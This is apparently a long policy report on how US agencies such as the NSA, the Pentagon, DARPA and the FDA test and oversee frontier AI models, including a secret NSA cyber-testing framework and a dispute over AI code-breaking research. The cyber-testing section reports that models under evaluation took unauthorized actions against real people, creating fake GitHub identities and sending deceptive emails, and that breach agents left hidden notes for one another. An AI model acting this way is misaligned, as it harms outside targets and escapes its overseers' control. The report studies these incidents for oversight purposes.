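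There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the department's structure offers some protection. Gil runs Genesis from the science side of the department, while NNSA is semi-autonomous and has its own administrator. NNSA's weapons scientists do not depend on AI companies for their expertise or their jobs. But both sides answer to the same Secretary, and NNSA is taking part in Genesis. NNSA announced that it was asking industry for ideas on classified AI development and long-term partnerships, with replies due in January 2026. CAISI has a related problem because it depends on developers' goodwill for access, though it does not rely on their products to do research.

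The conflict between evaluating AI developers' models and partnering with those developers probably matters least in narrow nuclear tests, where graders compare answers with known physics and developers have strong reasons to want problems found. It matters more for broad judgments about whether a model is safe to release, which involve more discretion and more money. Proposals to move CAISI into the department would make it responsible for both those judgments and the partnerships.

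*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that close partnerships also give hackers more ways in. The laboratories' classified weapons networks are not connected to the internet, but much of the joint work takes place on less protected systems. Someone trying to steal a company's model could end up with information related to nuclear weapons, and the government might mistake ordinary commercial spying for an attack on the nuclear arsenal. Testing raises the same concern, because a laboratory that holds copies of several unreleased models becomes a more attractive target.

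Gil has responded to critics mainly on money and priorities. In an interview for the program's first anniversary, he disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He had earlier told FedScoop that coverage was sometimes "overly centric on the AI" and that the program puts science and engineering first. That is a reasonable defense of a research program, and it also explains why the program isn't responsible for testing other people's models.

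Gil wants Congress to write Genesis into law and appropriate more money for research, Axios reported in June in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Such a law could reserve some of the platform's computing for tests of frontier models and give the decision to use it to someone who does not manage the partnerships.

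## The National Security Agency's testing of cyber capabilities

The NSA has taken on frontier oversight more directly than any other mission agency. It has had a duty to test frontier models since June 2, 2026, whereas the Energy Department runs Genesis without one. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 made the NSA's director responsible for deciding when a model's hacking ability is high enough to need special attention.

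### What section 3 provides

Trump gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security secretaries 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The Defense secretary acts through the NSA's director, and the Homeland Security secretary through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under the text the White House published, a participating developer would go through these steps.

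1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is still working on counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials measure the model's advanced cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark and compare the result with a classified threshold.
3. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other Defense officials.
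4. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. NIST's director helps design the process but is not among the officials the NSA director must consult about the determination, so CAISI has no guaranteed say in it. The section also includes no step for what happens if the tests reveal a danger.

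The wording is ambiguous about the director's power. Read literally, the "determination" is about where to set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as also covering the decision on each model, and most press reports describe it that way.

Section 3 cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but officials keep whatever powers other laws give them. Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. The administration later lifted the restrictions. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. It launched the model broadly in July, after the administration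 agreed.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion about the testing program. The events are good evidence that developers can't safely treat a federal request as optional, but much weaker evidence about the NSA, because the Commerce Department imposed the export controls and nobody has publicly tied them to an NSA test.

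### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the final version with companies the next day and decided not to publish it.

Outsiders know about the rulebook's contents only through unnamed people. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed-source, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk. Officials reportedly asked for models that are nearly ready to launch, which makes the test results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to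 fix a serious problem. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's own employees would face limits on using it. Those limits would address a real gap, since companies often use unreleased models internally before any outsider has tested them.

The White House told developers that the program would leave out open-weight models. These include the Chinese models closest to the American frontier. The NSA can test them anyway, so it loses little information, but it loses the chance to ask for changes before release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model afterwards.

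Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, gave the clearest on-the-record account of the agency's plans at a conference in August. "We want access to all the models," he said, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. In October, Adam Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished and that nobody outside it knew whether developers could share covered models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both critiques are one person's view. The NSA has not published its threshold or a list of designated models.

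### Why the job went to the NSA

Breaking codes and defending classified systems already required the NSA to have most of the skills needed to test a model's hacking ability. Its network specialists know how defended systems respond to an intruder, and its cryptographers can judge whether a mathematical shortcut found by a model matters in practice. These people already hold clearances, and the agency has facilities where testers could use unpublished software flaws as test questions without revealing them.

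In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, a column for Axios, VandeHei (2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models. This is too strong as a general claim, given CAISI's record and the National Nuclear Security Administration's testing of models for nuclear risks. It is more plausible for hacking. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at the NSA's headquarters compound in Fort Meade, Maryland, but there is no public count of how many test AI models.

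Most of this capacity is much older than frontier models and came from the NSA's code-breaking and defensive missions. The agency's recent use of AI may have added to it. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* that in September the agency's cybersecurity chief described tools that help analysts search huge collections of data and shorten work that takes days or weeks. The NSA has also tried Mythos on much harder work, testing whether it could hack into highly protected foreign networks, according to a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

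The NSA's trials are probably the best example of an agency's own AI work producing knowledge useful for oversight. Routine cyber tests are now too easy for the best models, but a well-defended foreign network remains difficult. Staff who have watched a model attack one know things about its ability that they couldn't learn from artificial puzzles. Whether that knowledge reaches CAISI is not public.

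### Chips and money

In May 2026 the NSA did not have the computers to run the newest models on its classified networks, according to current and former officials cited in *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, another New York Times report, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require a great deal of electricity and specialized liquid cooling. The intelligence agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years to build suitable data centers, so the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not test or use those versions on classified networks. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not cover the NSA at the time.

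Mythos could run on older chips, which helped the NSA keep working with it. The agencies could also have used their unclassified networks, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets. A test question can itself be secret if it describes a flaw in an adversary's network. The Los Alamos laboratory was ahead of the NSA in this respect, as it had had its own copy of OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified machine since 2025.

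The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, 600 times CAISI's budget for the year, to buy chips for the spy agencies. Congress still had to approve the money. There is no public record that it has, but lawmakers can approve intelligence spending in classified parts of the budget. The administration was also moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner. Even with the full sum, the agencies would have faced a long delay, because cloud companies must build classified data centers separately from their ordinary ones.

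It is also unclear how much the government spends on testing frontier models. The August article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer says that the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and others have spent billions on AI. That total includes both developing weapons that need less human control and testing whether AI could crack military networks and nuclear codes. Much of the money went to weapons and to defending the government's own systems, so the total is a poor measure of spending on oversight of commercial models, although the same chips and staff could serve both purposes.

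### The encryption episode

The NSA's influence on AI companies became visible in December 2026, after the companies' unreleased models helped find weaknesses in encryption. The public account draws on both official documents and reports from anonymous sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October | Anthropic puts AI code-breaking research on hold | One anonymous source |
| November | Google's cryptography research nearly stops | Two anonymous sources |
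| November 30 | Anthropic discloses a theoretical attack on two new encryption standards | Company's public post |
| December 2 | The NSA urges a faster move to new encryption; three federal bodies issue a calmer statement | Government documents |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they separately found weaknesses in encryption now in use | Joint company statement |
| December 6 | Axios reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models | Unnamed sources |
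| December 7 | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering limits on AI code-breaking research | Two anonymous sources |

*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post, cites sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their research at the NSA's request. A day earlier, VandeHei had said it was unclear whether all three had.

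Encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can instantly multiply two large prime numbers, but if they are large enough, it can't feasibly recover them from the product. A weakness is a shortcut that reduces the work of reversing the calculation. In the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The weaknesses are separate from the theoretical attack that Anthropic disclosed on November 30. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers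 found that this attack needs far more computing than existing methods, which are themselves impractical.

The government's two notices of December 2 seemed to conflict. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

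An invented example shows how both could be true. Suppose that breaking a code takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps and that El Capitan, the Livermore supercomputer, does one step per calculation. It would need about 6 trillion years. A shortcut that cut the work to 2<sup>100</sup> steps would make the attack 268 million times faster, but it would still take about 22,000 years. If a second discovery cut the work to 2<sup>80</sup> steps, the attack would take about eight days. The first shortcut would do no immediate harm, but it would be a good reason to change the code before someone found the second. The NSA added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so secrets that must be kept for decades are at risk even from a slow attack.

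The companies found and reported these weaknesses themselves, so the episode provides little evidence about the quality of the NSA's own tests. It provides more evidence about how well the NSA can interpret a result and act on it, the last two jobs of frontier oversight. The NSA understood what the mathematics meant for the government's systems, apparently persuaded leading developers to stop a line of research, and told owners of national security systems to list their vulnerable algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. CAISI also received the companies' warnings, according to VandeHei, but it has neither the code-breakers nor the authority over national security systems to do all this. No public account mentions a covered frontier model, so the NSA seems to have relied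 on requests and its standing with the companies.

### Limits on AI code-breaking research

The rules under discussion would go beyond requests and might require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Governments rarely require clearances for theoretical science. The NSA might also see any significant finding first, and companies might have to stop customers from using AI to look for weaknesses. The NSA has shared the proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding or which agency would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs.

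On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's role and called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". Industry figures and independent experts told Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, that controls would hurt national security. Their side's main argument, made in the joint statement, is that cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. American companies are also not the only ones doing this research, so stopping them would not stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same flaw. That argument is strong against a long pause but much weaker against giving the NSA an early look, which could give defenders a head start as long as the agency passes the warning on.

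### The report of rejected models

VandeHei's column goes further, describing something like "a secret regulatory regime" in which the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them. It adds that the administration, not specifically the NSA, has rejected or pulled back several models.

The column identifies no model, official or date for these rejections. The "several" could include Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were already public in June, in which case the claim adds little. If other models were rejected, officials have been doing something close to the preclearance that section 3 does not authorize. The Reuters report partly supports the claim, since it shows that companies have stopped work at the NSA's request. But it concerns research, and a company may give up a line of research more easily than a product it is about to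 sell. Until a developer or an official confirms a case, the claim that the NSA has blocked models is plausible but unproven.

### What a cyber test leaves out

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which the Center for American Progress summarizes, divides the risks from frontier models into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks such as mass job loss. A cyber benchmark covers one kind of misuse. A model could fall below the NSA's threshold and still deceive its users, give dangerous medical advice or resist being shut down, and the designation process would not detect these problems.

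Cyber tests can bring out such behavior by accident. Nolan reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cyber evaluations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so ordinary users would be less likely to see this behavior. Its researchers still do not fully understand why the models went beyond the test environment to real targets. A test that recorded only whether the model completed its hacking task would have missed these unauthorized actions, which were the most worrying result.

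The NSA's skills help with part of this problem. Its staff look for intruders in networks, and a model that escapes from a test leaves similar traces. OpenAI's researchers later found that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had been leaving notes for one another in a software repository and sharing partly finished attacks, which a network defender might well notice. The NSA's history gives it no special advantage in working out why a model deceives people or whether its good behavior in a test is sincere, because that is a different science.

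The agency is even less suited to studying harm to consumers. The law bars it from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what it may collect about Americans abroad. These protections are sensible, but studying how a chatbot affects teenagers or patients requires studying how Americans use it.

### Secrecy and outside checks

The case for keeping the tests themselves secret is strong. Developers who knew the questions could train their models to answer them, and publishing a test built from undisclosed software flaws would reveal those flaws to attackers. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal developers' code-breaking work, because developers handle their own security. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and the order requires safeguards for intellectual property.

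The case for secrecy is weaker for the framework's rules. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios only that the administration does not have to broadcast everything unclassified. Rules about who may use a submitted model, or who qualifies as a trusted partner, would reveal no software flaws. Trusted partners get the most capable models before their competitors do, so companies outside the framework have a direct interest in how officials choose partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public.

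Iris Liu, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, is more concerned with errors. She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. In a hypothetical benchmark with 100 tasks and a threshold of 70 correct answers, a model that would solve 65% of all such tasks would still reach the threshold about one time in six because of which tasks the NSA happened to pick. An outside reviewer could ask how many tasks there are and how close the model came to the threshold. Without that review, a developer cannot tell whether its model is dangerous or reached the threshold by chance.

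Liu suggests giving this work to federally funded research centers that already have cleared staff and secure facilities, such as MITRE's national security center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers don't depend on AI developers for money, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the reviewers, so the centers would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking. Reviews would also use up part of a 30-day window.

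CAISI provided a partial public check by publishing its assessments, until the administration stopped most of the publication in June. People outside the government have long had trouble learning about the NSA's own AI work. The ACLU's *Request Under Freedom of Information Act* (2024) sought records from the agency about how it uses AI.

### An examiner that uses the models

The NSA also wants to use powerful models itself. Under a national security directive issued in June, defense and intelligence agencies must form close partnerships with AI companies and make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. The White House let the NSA keep using Anthropic's models even after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A recently departed senior official said cutting off Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

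This need could bias the agency's judgments. If the agency gets a strong hacking model before the public does, it benefits from a longer delay in the public release. Officials who depend on one company's model might also hesitate to restrict that company. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the NSA has to choose between getting it fixed and keeping it secret for use against foreign networks.

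The NSA's response to weak encryption is evidence against the view that it puts its own spying first, because it publicly urged a faster move to stronger systems instead of keeping quiet. But several companies already knew of the weaknesses by then, which made the secret harder to keep. Software flaws are a more difficult case, because a flaw that only the NSA knows about can stay useful to it for years. Trump's order told the Treasury to consult the NSA in forming a clearinghouse that decides which flaws to patch first.

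## The Pentagon's AI and weapons-testing offices

Unlike the NSA, the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, have published much of what they built for testing, so outsiders can judge how well it suits frontier models. The AI office mostly built tools for image recognition. DARPA ran a contest for software that finds and repairs security flaws, which is much closer to CAISI's work.

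### From Maven to the Super Intelligence Office

Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, started Project Maven in April 2017 because analysts had more drone video than they could watch. People labeled objects in the footage, and contractors used those labels to train software to recognize things such as vehicles. Google, one of the contractors, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested, but the project continued with other companies.

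In June 2018 the Pentagon opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to spread AI across the armed forces, while Maven continued separately. The JAIC planned a shared platform for AI development, and in April 2020 the department asked industry for software to test the models on it, according to Nelson (2020). Within a year the JAIC was looking for contractors to provide testing for the Defense Department and "the entire U.S. government", according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The contracts had a ceiling of more than $249 million, which limited what agencies could order but didn't commit them to spending that much. If civilian agencies had used these contracts heavily, the government would have had a shared AI testing service almost three years before it created the AI Safety Institute.

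The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed the JAIC in 2022. Testing survived the move partly because Jane Pinelis continued to lead it. She had directed testing for Maven and then for the JAIC, and she led AI assurance at CDAO before leaving for a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) shows that by August 2022 the new office was planning common test software, red-teaming and the monitoring of systems already in use. The department split up Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images, took over the image-recognition work, and CDAO got the rest.

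On November 13, 2026, CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Its programs, solicitations and partnerships continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The announcement names two of the programs, the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, but does not mention testing. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations.

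Some public information about the office disappeared when it was renamed. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the new website names only two officials: Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, and his deputy, Andy Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's program director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were vacant. Before the renaming, the office's *Testing and Evaluation* page linked to its test software and four testing guides. An evaluator at another agency who wants help with those tools must now find out who is responsible for them.

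### Test software for image recognition

The office's main testing product is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of software libraries. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a slide presentation, explains that many military testers knew little about AI and that each program was paying for its own testing resources. The office wanted to get testers without AI expertise 80% to 90% of the way to a sound test.

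JATIC tests only the model, not the larger system that contains it. Its developers began with software that classifies images or finds objects in them. The first call for prototypes, in November 2022, excluded natural language processing, according to Bennet (2022).

JATIC's tools can test a program such as one that finds trucks in aerial photographs. One tool, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, alters the photographs as a real sensor might, for example by blurring them, and the tester counts how many more trucks the program misses. Another produces a "saliency map" of the parts of each image that most influenced the program's answer, which can reveal that it is recognizing roads instead of trucks. A third compares the program's answers with the human labels to find images that people probably labeled wrongly.

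Some of these tools came from earlier mission programs. The contractor Kitware developed the saliency software from a DARPA program on explainable AI and the robustness software from research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*. Kitware released both as open source, so they would remain available if the Pentagon stopped paying for them. Federal employees can request access to the full collection with a .gov email address.

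JATIC does well on two of the four questions about carry-over, because its tools last and other agencies can use them. It does badly on whether the tools fit general-purpose models. A tester can reword a question much as JATIC blurs a photograph, but JATIC's image tools cannot reword text. However, frontier models also interpret images, and the first tasks in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation are visual. NIST could use JATIC's robustness software in that evaluation to check whether a model still interprets images correctly under poor conditions. This would measure reliability, which is useful to a buyer, but would reveal little about whether someone could misuse the model.

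### Language models in the military

In February 2024, the office gave the company Scale AI a one-year contract to develop a way of testing language models. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the work would include test sets for military support tasks, such as organizing the findings of reports written after an operation. Such tests show whether a model helps staff do their jobs, but not how much it would help an attacker, which CAISI needs to know.

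The office's four testing guides apply to AI in general and cover the model, its integration with other systems, the people who use it and its performance in realistic missions. In December 2024 the office added a toolkit on the responsible use of generative AI. The office's most useful advice for frontier evaluators, given in its 2024 slides, is to test the person and the generative model as a unit. Uplift studies rest on the same idea. The slides also advise testers to save some data for later, because their first split between training and testing data will almost certainly be wrong.

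These ideas were not yet standard practice by September 2025. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025) was still working on an initial list of conditions for military testers to vary when testing a language model. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, urges the department to make benchmarks a formal part of its testing.

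The office's largest documented exercise on language models was a red-teaming pilot with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, which ended around the start of 2025. Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, reports that more than 200 military clinicians and health analysts compared three models for use in military medicine. They identified more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to HEAL Security. Judging the models' safety from that total would also require knowing how many conversations the participants had and how serious the problems were.

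The pilot does show that the Pentagon can recruit a large group of professionals for a test, which CAISI would find hard. Using two groups of 100 in the earlier uplift example would cut the standard error from 10 percentage points to about 6.

### The cut to the operational test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 to give the department testers who do not answer to the officials buying the weapons. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to The Washington Times (2025), so the order cut its staff by 52%.

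Hegseth wrote in the memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deliver weapons quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. At IFP's rate of $350,000 each, 52 fewer civilians would save only about $18 million, so most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere. Hegseth also ended all contractor staff support within seven days.

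GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives official figures for authorized civilian posts, which differ slightly from the number of people employed.

| Date | All civilian posts | Posts in the cyber assessment program |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 89 | 10 |
| June 2025 | 30 | 5 |
| January 2026 | 45 | 9 |

The office also reduced the number of weapons programs it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Even so, there were 3.8 programs per civilian post in January 2026, up from 3.0 before the cut. Staff told GAO that they were each overseeing more programs, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost secure workspace for classified programs. A contractor manages the office's test data, so stopping its contract disrupted access for about two months. CAISI could lose access to its test records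 in the same way if an outside organization held them.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called the cut to the Pentagon's test office "dangerous" in October 2025 and said it put oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, linked the cut to the contracts the Pentagon gave four frontier AI developers that summer. Khlaaf argued that proper testing takes much longer than the department had allowed and that the available results suggested the models would fall short of normal defense standards.

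The cut probably did little direct harm to frontier oversight, since the office mainly works on weapons. Its cyber assessment program, the part closest to CAISI's work, had nine of its ten posts back by January 2026, although new staff may have less experience than those who left. Khlaaf's argument is stronger for the military's use of frontier models, because the Pentagon is adopting them with fewer independent testers to tell generals when a system doesn't work.

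### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. Teams built systems that used language models to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. DARPA (2024) required the finalists to release their systems publicly in order to compete in the final and accept prizes.

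The organizers planted most of the flaws, writing them by hand with old flaws as inspiration so that a model could not simply recall the answer from its training data. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains the scoring.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that fixes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
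| A verdict on whether an automated security warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links these for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

A submission lost up to half its points as the deadline approached. Inaccurate teams also lost part of their score on each challenge: about 6% if half of their submissions were correct and 13% if 40% were. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>, where *r* is the share of correct submissions. At 90% accuracy the penalty is 0.01%, so the rule discouraged mass guessing while barely affecting teams that made a few mistakes.

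DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results. Zhang and colleagues later revised the results for the real flaws that the systems found by chance.

| | Planted flaws | Real flaws (DARPA) | Real flaws (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 63 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Found | 54 | 18 | 25 |
| Patched | 43 | 11 | 12 |

The teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%), up from 37% in the 2024 semifinal. They patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of the ones they found, although DARPA gives 68% as the share of flaws "identified" that they patched.

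#### What $152 bought

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and contrasted it with the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But any successful submission counted as a task, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, so $152 is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw.

The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models. At $152 per success, that is about 2,360 successes, but the seven teams would have made only 1,323 successful submissions even if each had triggered, patched and bundled every planted flaw. The count therefore probably includes repeats. One team submitted more than 1,200 triggering inputs for a single flaw. Total spending was about $8,300 per planted flaw patched, which overstates the cost of using one system because seven teams worked on the same flaws.

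#### What the scores measured

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whether their systems kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Trail of Bits and third-place Theori stopped making progress partway through, probably after a challenge based on the network tool Wireshark filled their disks with about a terabyte of files.

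The researchers also tried ordinary methods on the planted flaws. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs, triggered 34 of the 63, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code correctly patched 33. They concluded that a system reliably applying these methods would have finished in the top three. Evaluators of frontier models face the same difficulty, because a low score may reflect crashed software rather than a weak model.

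High scores can also mislead. Experts read the 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check and found that 20 were wrong. Some stopped the crash but left its cause in place, and others broke something else.

#### After the contest

DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Trail of Bits has worked with the Department of Health and Human Services on flaws in medical devices. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to join, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five.

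Academic researchers have used the contest's problems to evaluate models. *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (2024) used the contest's framework to measure whether language models can exploit planted flaws, and *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) used the contest's Java flaws to compare designs for patching systems.

CAISI's published tests do not come from JATIC or the AI Cyber Challenge. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon researchers, and CTF-Archive, which CAISI built from 285 hacking puzzles on an Arizona State University platform. It also uses two older benchmarks. NIST reports that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute also used ExploitBench to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI may use other tests in its unpublished assessments.

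### What a frontier evaluator could use today

The AI Cyber Challenge's problems would fill a gap in CAISI's published tests. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch, and measures how powerful an attack it can build. It does not test whether the model could have found the flaw. The contest's problems do, across 24 software projects, but they stop once a model has triggered the flaw. Using both would cover more of the path from searching code to taking control of a computer, though neither would show what a model can do against a defended network. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that current tests measure "the most bare bones fundamentals".

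Evaluators should not reuse the problems unchanged, because newer models may have trained on them since their release. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that about 25% of the patches agents wrote for another public set of security flaws closely resembled the original developers' fixes. When the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the same software and rewrote the surrounding code, that share fell to almost zero. CAISI could treat the contest's flaws the same way.

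The contestants' systems have become outdated faster than the problems have. Shen and colleagues gave 213 patching tasks to the three winning systems, all running on 2026 models, and to general-purpose coding agents.

| System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (first place in the contest) | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (second place) | 42.7% |
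| RoboDuck (third place) | 29.6% |

Buttercup and RoboDuck scored lower than Codex with the same model, so the model does not explain the difference. Parts of Atlantis follow fixed steps that its designers wrote for weaker models and that now hinder stronger ones. An evaluator who wants to measure the best a model can do should start with a current coding agent, and could add the contest's techniques where they still help.

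Shen and colleagues also offer a stricter way to grade patches, which tries many related inputs and compares the repaired program's output with that of a correct version. This catches many patches that merely hide a problem. Checking only whether the original crash had stopped made agents look 1.83 times as successful as they were.

Running such tests is cheap, but checking the answers takes more expensive labor. The 11 agents in the *PatchBench* study cost about $6,500 in total. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code on the planted flaws, the model cost $119.53, but reviewing its patches took a week of expert time, worth about $6,700 at IFP's rate. The most useful thing the Pentagon could lend CAISI for this work may therefore be people who can tell whether a patch fixes the flaw.

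## Health agencies: reviewing and monitoring medical AI

Unlike CAISI, the NSA and the Pentagon's testers, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to let a company sell an AI product, and it keeps some authority over the product after sale. A company that sells an unauthorized medical device usually breaks the law, while a frontier developer can legally ignore a CAISI finding.

### Which software counts as a device

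The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which depends mainly on what the software is for. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress narrowed this definition in the 21st Century Cures Act to exclude software for running a hospital office, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, or storing and displaying certain data. The act also excludes some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA recently updated its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions, and the Congressional Research Service calls the result "somewhat deregulatory".

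Because a medical device is defined by its purpose, the same language model may or may not count as one. An app that uses the model to adjust insulin doses is a device, but a general chatbot that answers questions about insulin usually is not. McCarty (2026) wrote in January, in *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, that generative AI had largely escaped FDA oversight so far, but he thought professional use of OpenAI's new ChatGPT Health might change that.

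### One device from application to sale

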